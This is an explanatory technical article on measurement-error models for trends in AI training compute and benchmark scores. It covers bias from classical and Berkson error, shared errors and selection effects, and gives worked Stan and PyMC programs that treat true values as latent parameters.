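# Measurement-error models for training compute and benchmark scores

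## Noisy readings and fitted lines: the background

A measurement-error model is a statistical model that separates a quantity of interest nobody observes directly from the recorded figure that stands in for it. Epidemiologists fit such models to data on diets and radiation doses, and measurement error is also a problem in astronomy, chemistry and econometrics, as Nab, van Smeden and colleagues note in *mecor* (2021), a paper on correction software. It also affects the study of AI progress, where people draw trend lines through figures that are themselves estimates.

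Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a public database of AI models, estimates, for example, that the training compute of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) was 3.4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch based this estimate on comments from Anthropic that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and its range runs from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of nine.

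Better documentation narrows the range of plausible compute figures, but seldom to a single value. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose developer reported roughly 2,500 chip-days of training. Epoch multiplied that time by the chip's peak speed, 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and by an assumed utilisation of 0.3, since real training never reaches peak speed. The result is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak, so a utilisation of 0.5 would have been an equally ordinary assumption, and it would have raised the estimate by two-thirds.

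Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are similarly imprecise. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks to estimate general capability on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.48 (interval 159.33 to 165.76) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.71 (interval 158.95 to 164.88). The two scores are less than a point apart, and each interval is about six points wide. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark result is always an inference about capability, never a direct measurement. The same model can score differently when an evaluator rephrases the questions, changes the sampling settings or alters the surrounding context.

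A forecaster wants to know how many operations Anthropic used to train a model and how capable that model is. Those are the true values, and the published figures are readings of them. Some gaps between the two arise because the published figure is defined differently from the true value, which no error model can correct. For example, Epoch AI counts only the final training run when it compares the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 by that count, but probably more when the experiments behind it are included.

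### Growth rates as slopes

Suppose training compute multiplies by the same factor *g* every year, so that after *t* years it stands at C = C₀·gᵗ. Taking logarithms to base 10 gives

log C = log C₀ + t·log g,

which is a straight line in *t*. Its slope, log g, is the number of powers of ten that compute gains per year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives the growth of training compute for frontier language models since 2020 in three equivalent forms: 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 powers of ten a year. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70, and a doubling is 0.30 powers of ten, which takes 0.30/0.70 of a year.

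Real models do not sit on the line, so the analyst has to fit one. Ordinary least squares picks the line that makes the sum of squared vertical distances from the points (the residuals) as small as possible. Write *y* for a logged reading and t̄ for the average date. The fitted slope is then

b̂ = Σ(t − t̄)·y / Σ(t − t̄)².

The standard error of the slope b̂ measures how much b̂ would vary across new sets of models scattered around the same line. The usual formula is s / √Σ(t − t̄)², where *s* is the standard deviation of the residuals. More models, a longer period or a tighter scatter shrink it. A 90% interval for the slope extends about 1.64 standard errors either side of b̂, and raising 10 to the power of each end gives an interval for the yearly growth factor. Many analysts use the bootstrap instead of the formula, refitting the line to many random resamples of the models. Epoch AI did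 this for the length of training runs, regressing the logarithm of training time on publication date for 38 large language models.

### Error in the outcome

The trend proper concerns true values:

z = a + b·t + u.

Here *z* is the true value, say the logarithm of the operations really used, and *u* is the distance between this model and the trend. The standard deviation of *u*, written σ, is the intrinsic scatter. Developers have different budgets, and their models would scatter around any trend even if every one of them published exact figures. A reading then adds error:

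y = z + e.

The measurement SD, τ, is the standard deviation of *e*. If Epoch's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a 90% interval, τ for that model is about 0.29 powers of ten.

Putting the two equations together gives y = a + b·t + (u + e), and anyone who fits a line to published figures, with no thought of measurement error, is fitting this equation. The fitted slope works out as

b̂ = b + Σ(t − t̄)(u + e) / Σ(t − t̄)².

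If the errors average zero and are unrelated to the date, the second term also averages zero, so the slope is unbiased. Nab and colleagues state the general result that random error in the outcome does not bias least-squares slopes.

Ordinary regression also estimates the slope's precision correctly. If *u* and *e* are independent, the points scatter around the line with variance σ² + τ². The residuals contain both *u* and *e*, so *s* estimates √(σ² + τ²), and the standard error includes the measurement error even though τ is never entered. Suppose 40 models have release dates with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the true slope is 0.70, and σ and τ are both 0.3. With perfect figures, the standard error would be about 0.032 and the 90% interval for growth would be 4.4× to 5.6× a year. With noisy figures, the regression correctly gives a larger standard error, about 0.045, and a wider interval,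 4.2× to 5.9×.

In this simplest case, ignoring measurement error does not make a trend look too precise, despite the common warning that it always does. An analyst who mistakenly thinks the bootstrap leaves out the error might add fresh random noise of size τ to every reading, refit the line thousands of times and combine the results with the bootstrap. This counts τ twice, which in the example needlessly raises the standard error to 0.055 and widens the interval to 4.1× to 6.2×.

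In the simple case, an analyst who ignores τ treats all the residual spread as real differences between models, though this does not distort the estimated growth rate. In the example, the models truly scatter by a factor of 2 around the trend but appear to scatter by a factor of 2.7, so the forecast range for the *true* compute of the next model would be too wide.

When the errors differ in size, the slope stays unbiased, but the ordinary standard error can be wrong. It treats all residuals alike, even though the earliest and latest models have the most leverage on the slope. The standard error is too small if the noisiest figures cluster at both ends of the period, and too large if they cluster in the middle. An error variance that rises steadily over the years does little harm, at least when the dates are evenly spread, because the less noisy early figures offset the noisier late ones.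 Robust standard errors, which most statistics packages offer, correct for unequal error variances. Giving more weight to the more precise figures also makes the slope more precise.

### Error in the predictor

Release dates are public and exact, so a regression of compute on date has a predictor free of measurement error. In a regression that estimates how much a benchmark score rises with each tenfold increase in compute, compute is the predictor, and its errors affect the fitted line differently than when compute is the outcome.

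Let the relation between true values be score = α + β·x + v, where *x* is true log compute and *v* is everything else that moves the score. The analyst sees only w = x + e. Error of this kind, in which the reading equals the true value plus independent noise, is classical error. The least-squares slope of the score on *w* settles at the covariance of the two divided by the variance of *w*. In the covariance the error drops out, because it has no relation to *x* or *v*, and β·var(x) remains. In the variance it does not drop out:

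slope = β · var(x) / (var(x) + τ²) = λβ.

The factor λ, called the reliability ratio, is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the readings. It lies between 0 and 1, so the slope shrinks towards zero, an effect called attenuation. *Measurement error in time-series analysis*, a simulation study in epidemiology, adds that correlation coefficients shrink too. The slope shrinks because noise in *w* spreads the points sideways on a scatter plot. Some of the models with the highest readings have large upward errors, and their scores reflect the smaller amount of compute that went into them.

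Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 index points, *v* has a standard deviation of 5 points, true log compute has a standard deviation of 1, and τ is 0.5. Then λ is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the estimated slope averages 8 points. With 40 models, the typical 90% interval is 6.4 to 9.6, which excludes the true value of 10. With 400 models, it narrows to 7.5 to 8.5, which is even further from 10. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the belief that large samples compensate for measurement error first among five myths. A larger sample does not reduce the bias. It can restore lost precision, but it may have to be 50 times larger when reliability is low.

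Reliability (λ) depends on how much the true values vary across the sample as well as on how accurate each estimate is. If an analyst keeps only the frontier models from a single year, and the standard deviation of their true log compute is 0.5 rather than 1, λ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 even though each estimate is as accurate as before.

When a regression has several predictors and one is badly measured, all the slopes are typically biased unless that predictor is uncorrelated with the others, according to *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025). Compute and release date correlate strongly, so a regression of scores on both will tend to give biased slopes for both. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes that with several predictors the bias can go in any direction, even under classical error, so the term "attenuation" is safe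 only for a straight-line fit with one predictor.

### Best guesses and Berkson error

The attenuation formula depends on readings that scatter around the truth. Many compute figures arise the other way round. When a developer says nothing about utilisation, the estimator enters a typical value, and the true values of the various models then scatter around the entered one. This is Berkson error:

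x = w + e, with *e* independent of *w*.

Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, give the standard example from occupational health, where researchers assign each worker the average exposure of the worker's occupational group. Stram, Preston and colleagues (2015), in *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*, imagine islands contaminated by a nuclear accident, where the average dose on each island is well known and individual doses vary around it.

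Substituting for *x* shows why this error is so much milder:

score = α + β·(w + e) + v = α + β·w + (β·e + v).

The error is now part of the residual and is unrelated to *w*, so the slope on *w* is β, with no attenuation. The residual variance grows by β²τ², and the ordinary standard error accounts for this increase, just as it does for noise in the outcome. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) points out that readings vary more than the true values under classical error and less under Berkson error. In the Berkson case, the readings are typical values, which leave out some of the true variation.

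Regression calibration, a popular correction, turns the first kind of error into the second. It replaces each reading with the best guess of the true value given that reading. In the plain linear case the guess is μ + λ·(w − μ), where μ is the mean, so each reading's distance from the mean is multiplied by λ. A regression on the shrunken readings has slope λβ/λ, which is β. The analyst must also estimate the calibration equation, which adds uncertainty. In a study of potassium intake and hypertension, Boe and colleagues found that the standard error from ordinary software, which ignores this added uncertainty, was 11% too small.

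This protection holds only if the Berkson error is unrelated to the outcome and to the other predictors. Boe and colleagues therefore require the calibration equation to include every covariate in the main regression. For example, if the main regression includes the date, a guess at a model's compute made without considering its year will generally fail this condition. The relation must also be linear. In logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to a probability, estimates under Berkson error are only approximately right, and the percentage of benchmark questions that a model answers correctly tends to follow such a curve.

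Using best guesses for the outcome can also bias the fitted line. If someone has pulled the figures towards an overall mean without regard to date, early values will be too high, late ones too low, and the estimated growth rate too small. The bias therefore depends on how the estimates were made, and a real dataset usually mixes types of error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* cites research on radon in which some people had noisy individual measurements and the rest had the average for their area. A compute database has a similar mix if some rows contain reported figures and others contain typical values.

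### Errors that do not cancel

So far each error has been drawn separately. Errors shared by many readings are harder to handle, although taking logarithms deals with the most obvious case. If every compute figure is 1.5 times too high, every logged reading rises by 0.18, which changes the intercept *a* but not the growth rate.

An error shared by all the readings biases the fitted slope if it drifts with time. If the error grows by *d* a year, so that e = d·t plus noise, the fitted slope is b + d on average. The residuals can't be used to detect this bias, because the points fit the wrong line as well as they would have fitted the right one. If real utilisation rose from 0.3 to 0.5 over five years while the estimator still assumed 0.3, the readings would fall behind by 0.044 powers of ten a year, and true growth of 5.0× a year would look like 4.5×. Epoch AI avoided one such drift when it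 declined to infer the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its benchmark scores. Training methods had improved since the comparison models were released, so the inferred figure would probably have been too high. Benchmark scores can also drift, for instance if evaluators get better each year at eliciting good answers from models.

Whether to call this bias or false precision depends on what the analyst knows. A drift of known size is a bias, and the analyst can subtract it. If the analyst knows only that *d* is probably within a few hundredths of zero, they should widen the interval. With a standard deviation of 0.04 for *d*, the interval of 4.2× to 5.9× in the earlier example becomes 4.0× to 6.3×, and adding more models will not reduce the extra width. The same problem occurs in radiation epidemiology. In the Hanford Thyroid Disease Study, uncertainty about the total amount of radioactive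 iodine released from a nuclear site affected every participant's estimated dose. Stram and colleagues report that ignoring this kind of shared error makes confidence intervals too narrow but does not invalidate the test of whether there is any effect.

A smaller group of models can also share an error, as when the figures for one developer's models all depend on the same hint about its hardware. Ten such figures provide less information than ten independent ones. If the models are close together in time, the ordinary standard error will be too small.

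Selecting the highest readings causes a different problem, because it favors models with positive errors. Suppose two models have the same true ability and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation τ. The higher of their two readings will exceed the true value by 0.56τ on average. With ten such models, the highest reading will exceed it by 1.54τ on average. If a field grew from two equally able models to ten, its top score would therefore rise by almost one standard deviation of measurement error, on average, with no gain in ability. A trend fitted only to record-setting models is thus too high on average, and its slope is also biased if the excess changes over time.

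Then there is error in one variable that has a connection with the other variable in the regression. Where developers disclose little, Epoch sometimes fits curves of benchmark score against compute for well-documented models and reads the missing compute off the curve. A model that does unusually well for its size then looks like a bigger model. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, DeepSeek-v2 came out at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP against a true 1.0 × 10²⁴. The attenuation formula gains a term:

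slope = (β·var(x) + cov(e, v)) / (var(x) + τ²).

The covariance can have either sign, so the estimated slope can be too high or too low. If every compute figure came from a line with a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, all the points would lie on that line, and a regression of score on compute would return 10 with a standard error of zero, whatever the true slope. Epoch AI therefore says that analyses of benchmarks against compute should exclude compute estimates made this way. *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (2018) explains that errors in an outcome cause bias in the same way when they depend on the predictors or on the predictors' errors.

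An ordinary least-squares fit fares as follows in each situation.

| Situation | Slope | Ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent error of equal size in the outcome | Unbiased | Correct |
| Independent error of unequal size in the outcome | Unbiased | Too narrow if the noisiest readings lie at the ends of the period, too wide if in the middle |
| One error common to all logged readings | Unbiased; only the level moves | Correct |
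| Error common to a group of readings | Unbiased if the group errors average zero | Too narrow if the group sits together in time |
| Error that drifts with time | Biased by the rate of drift | Too narrow if the drift is unknown |
| Classical error in a single predictor | Biased towards zero | Centres on the wrong value |
| Independent Berkson error in the predictor | Unbiased if the relation is linear | Correct |
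| Selection of the highest readings | Biased if the excess changes over time | Unreliable, since the selected errors are no longer independent draws |
| Error related to the other variable | Biased in either direction | Centres on the wrong value, and can be far too narrow |

Correcting any of the harmful cases requires information from outside the regression. With one reading per model, the residuals around a trend can be used to estimate the sum σ² + τ², but not how much of it is measurement error. Nab and colleagues describe the usual remedies, which include measuring the true value for a subset of cases and taking repeated independent readings of the same case. Epoch's test on models with known compute is a small example of the first remedy, and it put the average error of benchmark-based estimates at a factor of 2.2. For most other compute figures, the only guide to τ is how far off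 the person who made the estimate thinks it might be. *Measurement Error and Meta-Analysis*, a chapter in the guide to Stan, a language for Bayesian models, shows how to use such a value of τ by treating every true value as an unknown parameter and estimating all of them together with the line.

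## Writing the measurement into a Stan or PyMC program

A program in Stan, PyMC or NumPyro is mostly a list of probability statements about how the data could have arisen. From these statements and the data, the software produces posterior draws, which are thousands of sets of parameter values in which the most plausible values appear most often. To allow for measurement error, the analyst declares the true values as parameters and adds a statement about how the measurements scatter around them.

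Bayesian treatments of measurement error date back at least to Zellner (1971), and by the early 1990s researchers were fitting such models by random sampling, as Stan does. Stan's *Bayesian measurement error model*, an older page of the same guide, cites a 1992 book chapter by Clayton and a 1993 article by Richardson and Gilks, both in epidemiology, for treating true values as missing data. The usual textbook is *Measurement Error in Nonlinear Models* by Carroll, Ruppert, Stefanski and Crainiceanu (2006). Astronomers needed a version for objects whose measurements differ in precision and whose true values also scatter around the trend. *Linear Regression for Astronomical Data with Measurement Errors and Intrinsic Scatter* (Akritas and Bershady, 1996) handles both without Bayesian methods. *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (Kelly, 2007) gives a Bayesian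 treatment with the same structure as the Stan program below.

### The program line by line

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the slope of benchmark score on log compute, knows the standard deviation of the measurement error in the compute readings, and has subtracted each column's mean from its values.

```stan
data {
  int<lower=0> N;
  vector[N] x_meas;       // readings of log compute
  real<lower=0> tau;      // measurement SD
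  vector[N] y;            // benchmark scores
}
parameters {
  vector[N] x;            // true log compute
  real mu_x;
  real<lower=0> sigma_x;
  real alpha;
  real beta;
  real<lower=0> sigma;
}
model {
  x ~ normal(mu_x, sigma_x);             // population distribution
  x_meas ~ normal(x, tau);               // measurement model
  y ~ normal(alpha + beta * x, sigma);   // regression
  alpha ~ normal(0, 10);
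  beta ~ normal(0, 10);
  sigma ~ cauchy(0, 5);
}
```

The data block holds the readings, `x_meas`, and the parameters block holds the true values, `x`, which would be data in an ordinary regression. With 40 AI models, the program has 45 unknowns: the 40 true values, the line's intercept and slope, the scatter around the line, and two numbers that describe the population of true values. `tau` is data because the analyst has to supply it. It can be a vector, with a small value for a well-documented model and a large one for a model whose reading is a guess.

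The first statement in the model block gives the true values a normal population distribution, whose mean and standard deviation Stan estimates along with the other parameters. The second is the measurement model, in which each reading scatters around its true value. The regression statement looks the same as before, except that the values of `x` are now unknown.

Three declarations differ from those in the Stan guide. The guide declares both `x` and `x_meas` as arrays, but Stan cannot multiply an array by a number, as the regression line requires for `x`. It also omits the lower bound that stops `sigma_x` from going negative. Subtracting the averages also matters because of the priors. Without it, `alpha` would be the predicted score of a model trained with a single operation. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 50 and each tenfold increase adds 10 points, `alpha` would be −200,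 twenty standard deviations from the centre of its prior.

### How far one reading moves

A single population mean is too crude for AI models, because training compute has grown every year. Clayton let the mean depend on covariates free of error, and release date is an obvious one:

```stan
x ~ normal(gamma0 + gamma1 * t, sigma_x);
```

Take a model whose date suggests 10²⁴·⁵ operations, with a spread of 0.5 powers of ten. Its reading is 10²⁵·⁵, with a measurement SD of 0.61, so the 90% interval around the reading extends a factor of ten either way. Leave its benchmark score aside for now. The date and the reading each supply a normal distribution for the true value, and multiplying them gives another normal. Its precision (one over the variance) is the sum of the two precisions, and its mean is the precision-weighted average:

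precision = 1/0.61² + 1/0.5² = 2.69 + 4.00 = 6.69

mean = (2.69 × 25.5 + 4.00 × 24.5) / 6.69 = 24.90

SD = 1/√6.69 = 0.39

The best guess is 8 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the published figure. The correction is this large because only about one in 44 models of that date truly used 10²⁵·⁵ operations or more, but about one in ten would have a reading that high, since readings scatter more widely than true values. Most models with such readings are therefore more ordinary ones with upward errors.

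With a measurement SD of 0.1, the posterior mean would be 25.46, close to the reading. Stansbury's *Measurement and Misclassification* (2024), a PyMC version of lectures by the anthropologist Richard McElreath, shows the same pattern for divorce rates in US states, where the least certain figures move furthest towards the trend line. This adjustment is right on average but can be wrong for a particular model. If a developer used ten times the usual amount of compute and documented it badly, the program will underestimate that model's compute.

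### Error in both variables, and Berkson error

Benchmark scores are readings too. To include their error, the analyst declares the true scores `z` as parameters and gives each variable its own measurement SD:

```stan
x ~ normal(mu_x, sigma_x);
x_meas ~ normal(x, tau_x);
z ~ normal(alpha + beta * x, sigma);
y_meas ~ normal(z, tau_y);
```

The intrinsic scatter `sigma` belongs to the true scores, and `tau_y` to the readings of them. The PyMC program is nearly a transcription:

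```python
with pm.Model():
    mu_x = pm.Normal("mu_x", 0, 10)
    sigma_x = pm.HalfNormal("sigma_x", 5)
    alpha = pm.Normal("alpha", 0, 10)
    beta = pm.Normal("beta", 0, 10)
    sigma = pm.HalfNormal("sigma", 10)
    x = pm.Normal("x", mu_x, sigma_x, shape=N)
    pm.Normal("x_meas", x, tau_x, observed=x_meas)
    z = pm.Normal("z", alpha + beta * x, sigma, shape=N)
    pm.Normal("y_meas", z, tau_y, observed=y_meas)
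    draws = pm.sample()
```

PyMC marks data with `observed=` and NumPyro with `obs=`. *Missing Data and Other Opportunities*, a NumPyro translation of a chapter in McElreath's textbook *Statistical Rethinking*, has a complete example, but it takes one shortcut that is worth avoiding. It rescales the predictor's readings to a standard deviation of 1, then gives the population distribution of the true values the same fixed standard deviation. True values vary less than readings, so that distribution is too wide. With a reliability ratio of 0.8, the estimated slope is 4% too low. Stansbury's version avoids the problem by giving the predictor its own regression on a covariate, as Clayton did.

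If the figures are best guesses with Berkson error, the true values scatter around the recorded ones, and a single line replaces both the population distribution and the measurement model:

```stan
x ~ normal(x_meas, tau);
```

`mu_x` and `sigma_x` then disappear. Skarstein, Martino and Muff (2023) point out in *A joint Bayesian framework for missing data and measurement error* that no population model is necessary here because the line already defines `x` given the recorded figure. They also combine the two types of error using an intermediate quantity `r`, which has the population distribution. The reading scatters around `r` with classical error, and the true value scatters around `r` with Berkson error. A compute figure built from a noisy report of chip-days and a typical utilisation would fit that description.

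### Why the population distribution matters

It is easy to leave out `x ~ normal(mu_x, sigma_x)`, and the program still runs without it. Stan then gives `x` a flat prior, which treats every value as equally plausible in advance. Joseph (2013), in *Errors-in-variables models in stan*, leaves the line out, and so does the code in *Measurement error*, a thread on Stan's user forum. Under a flat prior, a reading `x_meas` implies that the true `x` is normal around `x_meas` with standard deviation τ, which is the Berkson line above. The program therefore models a different type of error, and the slope stays attenuated.

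Bartlett and Desmond (2023) derive this result in *Marginalised Normal Regression*. With equal errors, the most probable slope under a flat prior is the least-squares slope, which is the covariance of the readings divided by the variance of the predictor's readings. In the earlier example, where the true slope was 10 and least squares gave 8, the measurement-error program would also give 8. It would also overestimate the intrinsic scatter, giving 5.4 points instead of 5. Kelly made the same point about the slope in 2007 and added that a histogram of the readings is usually enough to rule out a flat distribution.

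In Joseph's simulation the omission does little harm, because the true values are spread so widely that reliability is above 0.9. It would do much more harm with compute readings for frontier models from a single year.

A normal distribution for the true values can work even when the population is not normal. Bartlett and Desmond prove that, with constant errors and a very large sample, the bias in the slope vanishes whatever the population's shape, provided the program estimates the distribution's centre and width. Kelly simulated 270,000 datasets with a skewed population and found the slope approximately unbiased even when the errors were severe. Both papers also offer mixtures of several normal curves, though Bartlett and Desmond found that one was nearly always enough. Even when the slope is unbiased, a poor population curve will bias the estimates of some individual true values.

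A regression of compute on date needs no extra line. Compute is the outcome there, and the trend itself serves as the population distribution.

### Integrating out the true values

When the error is in the outcome, the program can do without the true values altogether. For compute on date, the statements are

z ~ normal(a + b·t, σ)

y ~ normal(z, τ)

so that, as before, y = a + b·t + u + e. The sum of two independent normal variables is normal, and the variances add. Averaging over every possible *z* therefore leaves

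y ~ normal(a + b·t, √(σ² + τ²)).

In Stan, one line replaces two, and N parameters disappear:

```stan
y_meas ~ normal(a + b * t, sqrt(square(sigma) + square(tau)));
```

If `tau` is a vector, each point has its own total variance, and more precise readings get more weight. If the errors are all equal, the model is ordinary regression with the residual variance split in two, which is why ignoring the error did not distort the estimated growth rate in the simplest case.

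The version of *Missing Data and Other Opportunities* for brms, an R package that writes Stan code, fits both forms to the divorce rates of the 50 US states, which have much larger standard errors for small states than for large ones. The coefficient on median age at marriage is −0.54 with the true rates integrated out and −0.55 with them kept as parameters, and σ is 1.12 and 1.13 respectively. A regression that ignores the standard errors gives −0.98 and a σ of 1.52. Its σ is higher because it includes measurement error. The slope differs because that regression gives a noisy figure for a small state as much influence as a precise one for a large state. With only 50 states, even an unbiased method can give an estimate far from the better-weighted one.

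The same algebra works for error in a predictor, and it shows where the correction comes from. Kelly writes the reading and the outcome as a pair with a joint normal distribution. With a precisely measured score, the pair has

var(x_meas) = σₓ² + τ²

cov(x_meas, y) = β·σₓ²

var(y) = β²·σₓ² + σ².

Because τ² is known, the program can find σₓ² from the first equation and β from the second. In the running example, the variance of the readings is 1.25 and the covariance is 10. Least squares divides 10 by 1.25, while the measurement-error model in effect subtracts the error variance of 0.25 first and divides 10 by 1. An analyst could do that subtraction by hand, and *Measurement Error Models in Astronomy* (Kelly, 2011) reviews estimators that use it. In small samples with large errors, the remainder can be close to zero, which makes the slope very large, or negative, which reverses its sign. Requiring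 `sigma_x` to be positive prevents the reversal, but the interval for β will still be very wide.

Integrating out also avoids a sampling problem. When σ is close to zero, every true value has to lie almost on the line, and true values that lie almost on the line imply a σ close to zero. Kelly's sampler could stay trapped in that loop for a long time, especially with large measurement errors or few data points. Stan and NumPyro use a better sampler, but σ is still the parameter to check. In the NumPyro divorce example, 2,000 draws contain as much information about σ as 832 independent ones, the lowest figure for any parameter. If the analyst wants to keep the true values, the standard remedy is to sample each one's distance from the line in units of σ:

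```stan
z = a + b * t + sigma * z_raw;   // with z_raw ~ std_normal()
```

*The Galaxy Case*, a NumPyro example with noisy velocities, makes this change with a built-in function. But keeping the true values is not always slower. According to Stan's older page, the version with latent values was about twice as efficient in a related problem with rounded data.

### What the data cannot reveal about the error

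The integrated form also shows why the analyst has to supply τ, since only the sum σ² + τ² appears in it. Intrinsic scatter σ of 0.3 with a measurement SD τ of 0.3 gives a total variance of 0.18, and σ of 0.4 with τ of 0.14 gives about the same total, so the two fit any dataset equally well. If the analyst declares `tau` as a parameter with a vague prior, Stan will run and print an interval for it, but the priors determine how the total variance is split between σ² and τ².

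The ambiguity between real scatter and measurement error doesn't affect the growth rate in a trend in compute, but it does affect the slope when compute is a predictor. A normal model of a reading and a score has five observable features (two means, two variances and a covariance) and six unknowns (α, β, σ, μₓ, σₓ and τ). In the running example, the variance of the scores is 125. If τ is zero, all the scatter is real and the slope is 8. If σ is zero, all the scatter comes from the compute readings and the slope is 125/10, or 12.5. Every slope in between fits the data equally well, and adding more AI models to the data will not narrow the range.

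Repeated readings make it possible to estimate the measurement SD, τ, because the true value cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. If y₁ and y₂ are two independent readings of the same AI model, then y₁ − y₂ contains only their errors and has variance 2τ². Joseph's program uses 30 cases, ten of them with three readings each, and estimates the measurement SD as an additional parameter. The true value must stay fixed between readings, which Joseph cautions is not the case for the weight of frogs that urinate during handling.

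A model's true training compute doesn't change between estimates, but independent estimates are harder to get. An analyst can estimate compute once from chip-days and once from parameter count and training data, and the difference is informative about τ. Two chip-day estimates that both assume 30% utilisation will agree even if utilisation was 45%, so their difference would make τ look far too small.

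### One more parameter for a shared error

An error common to several readings takes one parameter, `delta`, and a column `h` that records how strongly each reading depends on it:

```stan
delta ~ normal(0, omega);
y_meas ~ normal(z + delta * h, tau);
```

If the error comes from a guess about one developer's hardware, `h` is 1 for that developer's models and 0 for the rest. If every figure has the same bias, `h` is 1 for all models. If the bias drifts over time, `h` is the number of years from the middle of the period.

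The analyst chooses `omega` from outside knowledge. If the guess about hardware could easily be off by a quarter, a value of 0.1 powers of ten is reasonable. Suppose the developer has ten models and τ is 0.3. With independent errors alone, the average of the ten readings would have an error of about 0.095. The shared error raises this to 0.14, and it would stay above 0.1 even with a hundred models.

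The data may help estimate `delta` when it applies to a single developer, whose readings might all lie above everyone else's trend. But that developer might simply train larger models, and then the program would treat a real difference as an error. Adding a separate parameter for the developer's true departure from the trend guards against this but makes the results depend more on the priors. A drift is harder to estimate because the readings depend only on the sum of true growth and drift, so with a vague prior on growth the posterior for `delta` is the same as its prior. Including `delta` is still useful because it widens the interval for growth by the right amount, as it did from 4.2×–5.9× to 4.0×–6.3× in the earlier example.

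### One program or two stages

Many analyses have two stages. One person estimates the true values and publishes them, and another uses them in a regression. Regression calibration works this way, and *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* calls it the most popular correction in nutritional research. The two-stage approach is simpler, and it is sometimes the only option for someone without the original data. Whether it gives the right slope depends on what the first stage passes to the second.

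McElreath warns against reducing a distribution to its average before a regression: "Do not average. Instead, model." Drawing a value from each model's uncertainty range, running the regression, repeating this thousands of times and pooling the slopes is a poor way to follow this advice. It needlessly widens the interval when the estimates are outcomes, as in the earlier example of added noise, and makes the slope itself less accurate when they are predictors.

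The reason is short. Let the reading be w = x + e, where *e* has variance s². Under a flat prior, the posterior for the true value is normal around *w* with variance s², so a draw from it is

x* = w + e′ = x + e + e′.

The reading's own error *e* is still there, and the draw has added an independent error *e′* of the same size. The draw therefore scatters around the truth with variance 2s². A compute figure with a measurement SD of 0.61 turns into draws that miss the true value by 0.86. As a predictor, such a draw gives the slope

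β·var(x) / (var(x) + 2s²),

with 2s² where the formula for the readings has only s². In the running example the slope is 6.7, against 8 for the readings and a true value of 10. More draws only settle the answer more firmly at 6.7.

The same algebra gives the slope for other choices of predictor, assuming a large sample and a known population distribution.

| Predictor in the second regression | Average slope (true value 10) |
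|---|---|
| The reading | 8.0 |
| A draw under a flat prior | 6.7 |
| The posterior mean given the reading and the population | 10.0 |
| A draw given the reading and the population | 8.0 |
| The posterior mean from the joint program | 11.3 |
| A draw from the joint program | 10.0 |

With a population distribution, the posterior mean works because the error it leaves is Berkson error, but the posterior draws are still too weakly related to the scores, even though they have the right spread. In the joint model, Kelly's formula for a true value combines the reading and the population with a third term for the outcome, which has precision β²/σ². In the example this is 100/25, or 4, the same as the precision of the compute reading. If a model has average compute according to its reading but scores 10 points above average, the joint program raises its estimated compute by 0.44 powers of ten, a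 factor of 2.8. A first stage that doesn't use the scores can't make that adjustment, so its draws dilute the relation between compute and scores.

The joint program also carries the uncertainty about every parameter through to the slope, and it can include models with no published compute. Skarstein and colleagues treat a missing value as a measurement with infinite error variance. In Stan, the analyst leaves such a model out of the measurement statement, and Stan estimates its `x` from the population distribution and the score. This assumes that whether a figure is missing depends only on things in the dataset, such as the date. The assumption fails if developers withhold figures mainly for their largest runs.

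Adjusting the compute estimates for the scores also has a drawback. If the relation between compute and scores is curved, or some developers have much better training data, a joint program with a straight line and one σ will shift the compute estimates to fit that incorrect model. A two-stage analysis keeps this error out of the compute estimates, though the error can still affect its slope.

The joint program uses the scores to estimate compute, so its compute estimates should not be reused as if they were independent readings. In the example, regressing the scores on the posterior means for compute gives a slope of 11.3, which is steeper than the true slope. Anyone who publishes such estimates should publish the original readings too.

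## How fast training compute grows when compute is estimated

Developers seldom publish the number of operations they used to train a model. In November 2026, Epoch AI's database had a compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, and many of those figures were Epoch's estimates. Researchers estimate the trend in training compute by regressing these figures on release date. Because compute is the outcome in this regression, independent errors in it do not bias the estimated growth rate, and the ordinary confidence interval is still correct. Whether the errors are independent depends on how Epoch arrives at the figures.

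### Where a compute figure comes from

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. The first is to count operations. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (an adjustable number in the network) takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

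C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token counts again each time the developer repeats the data. Meta trained Llama 2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, so C is 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The uncertain factor is whichever count the developer keeps back. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula needs the number of active parameters, and the total size is not a good substitute.

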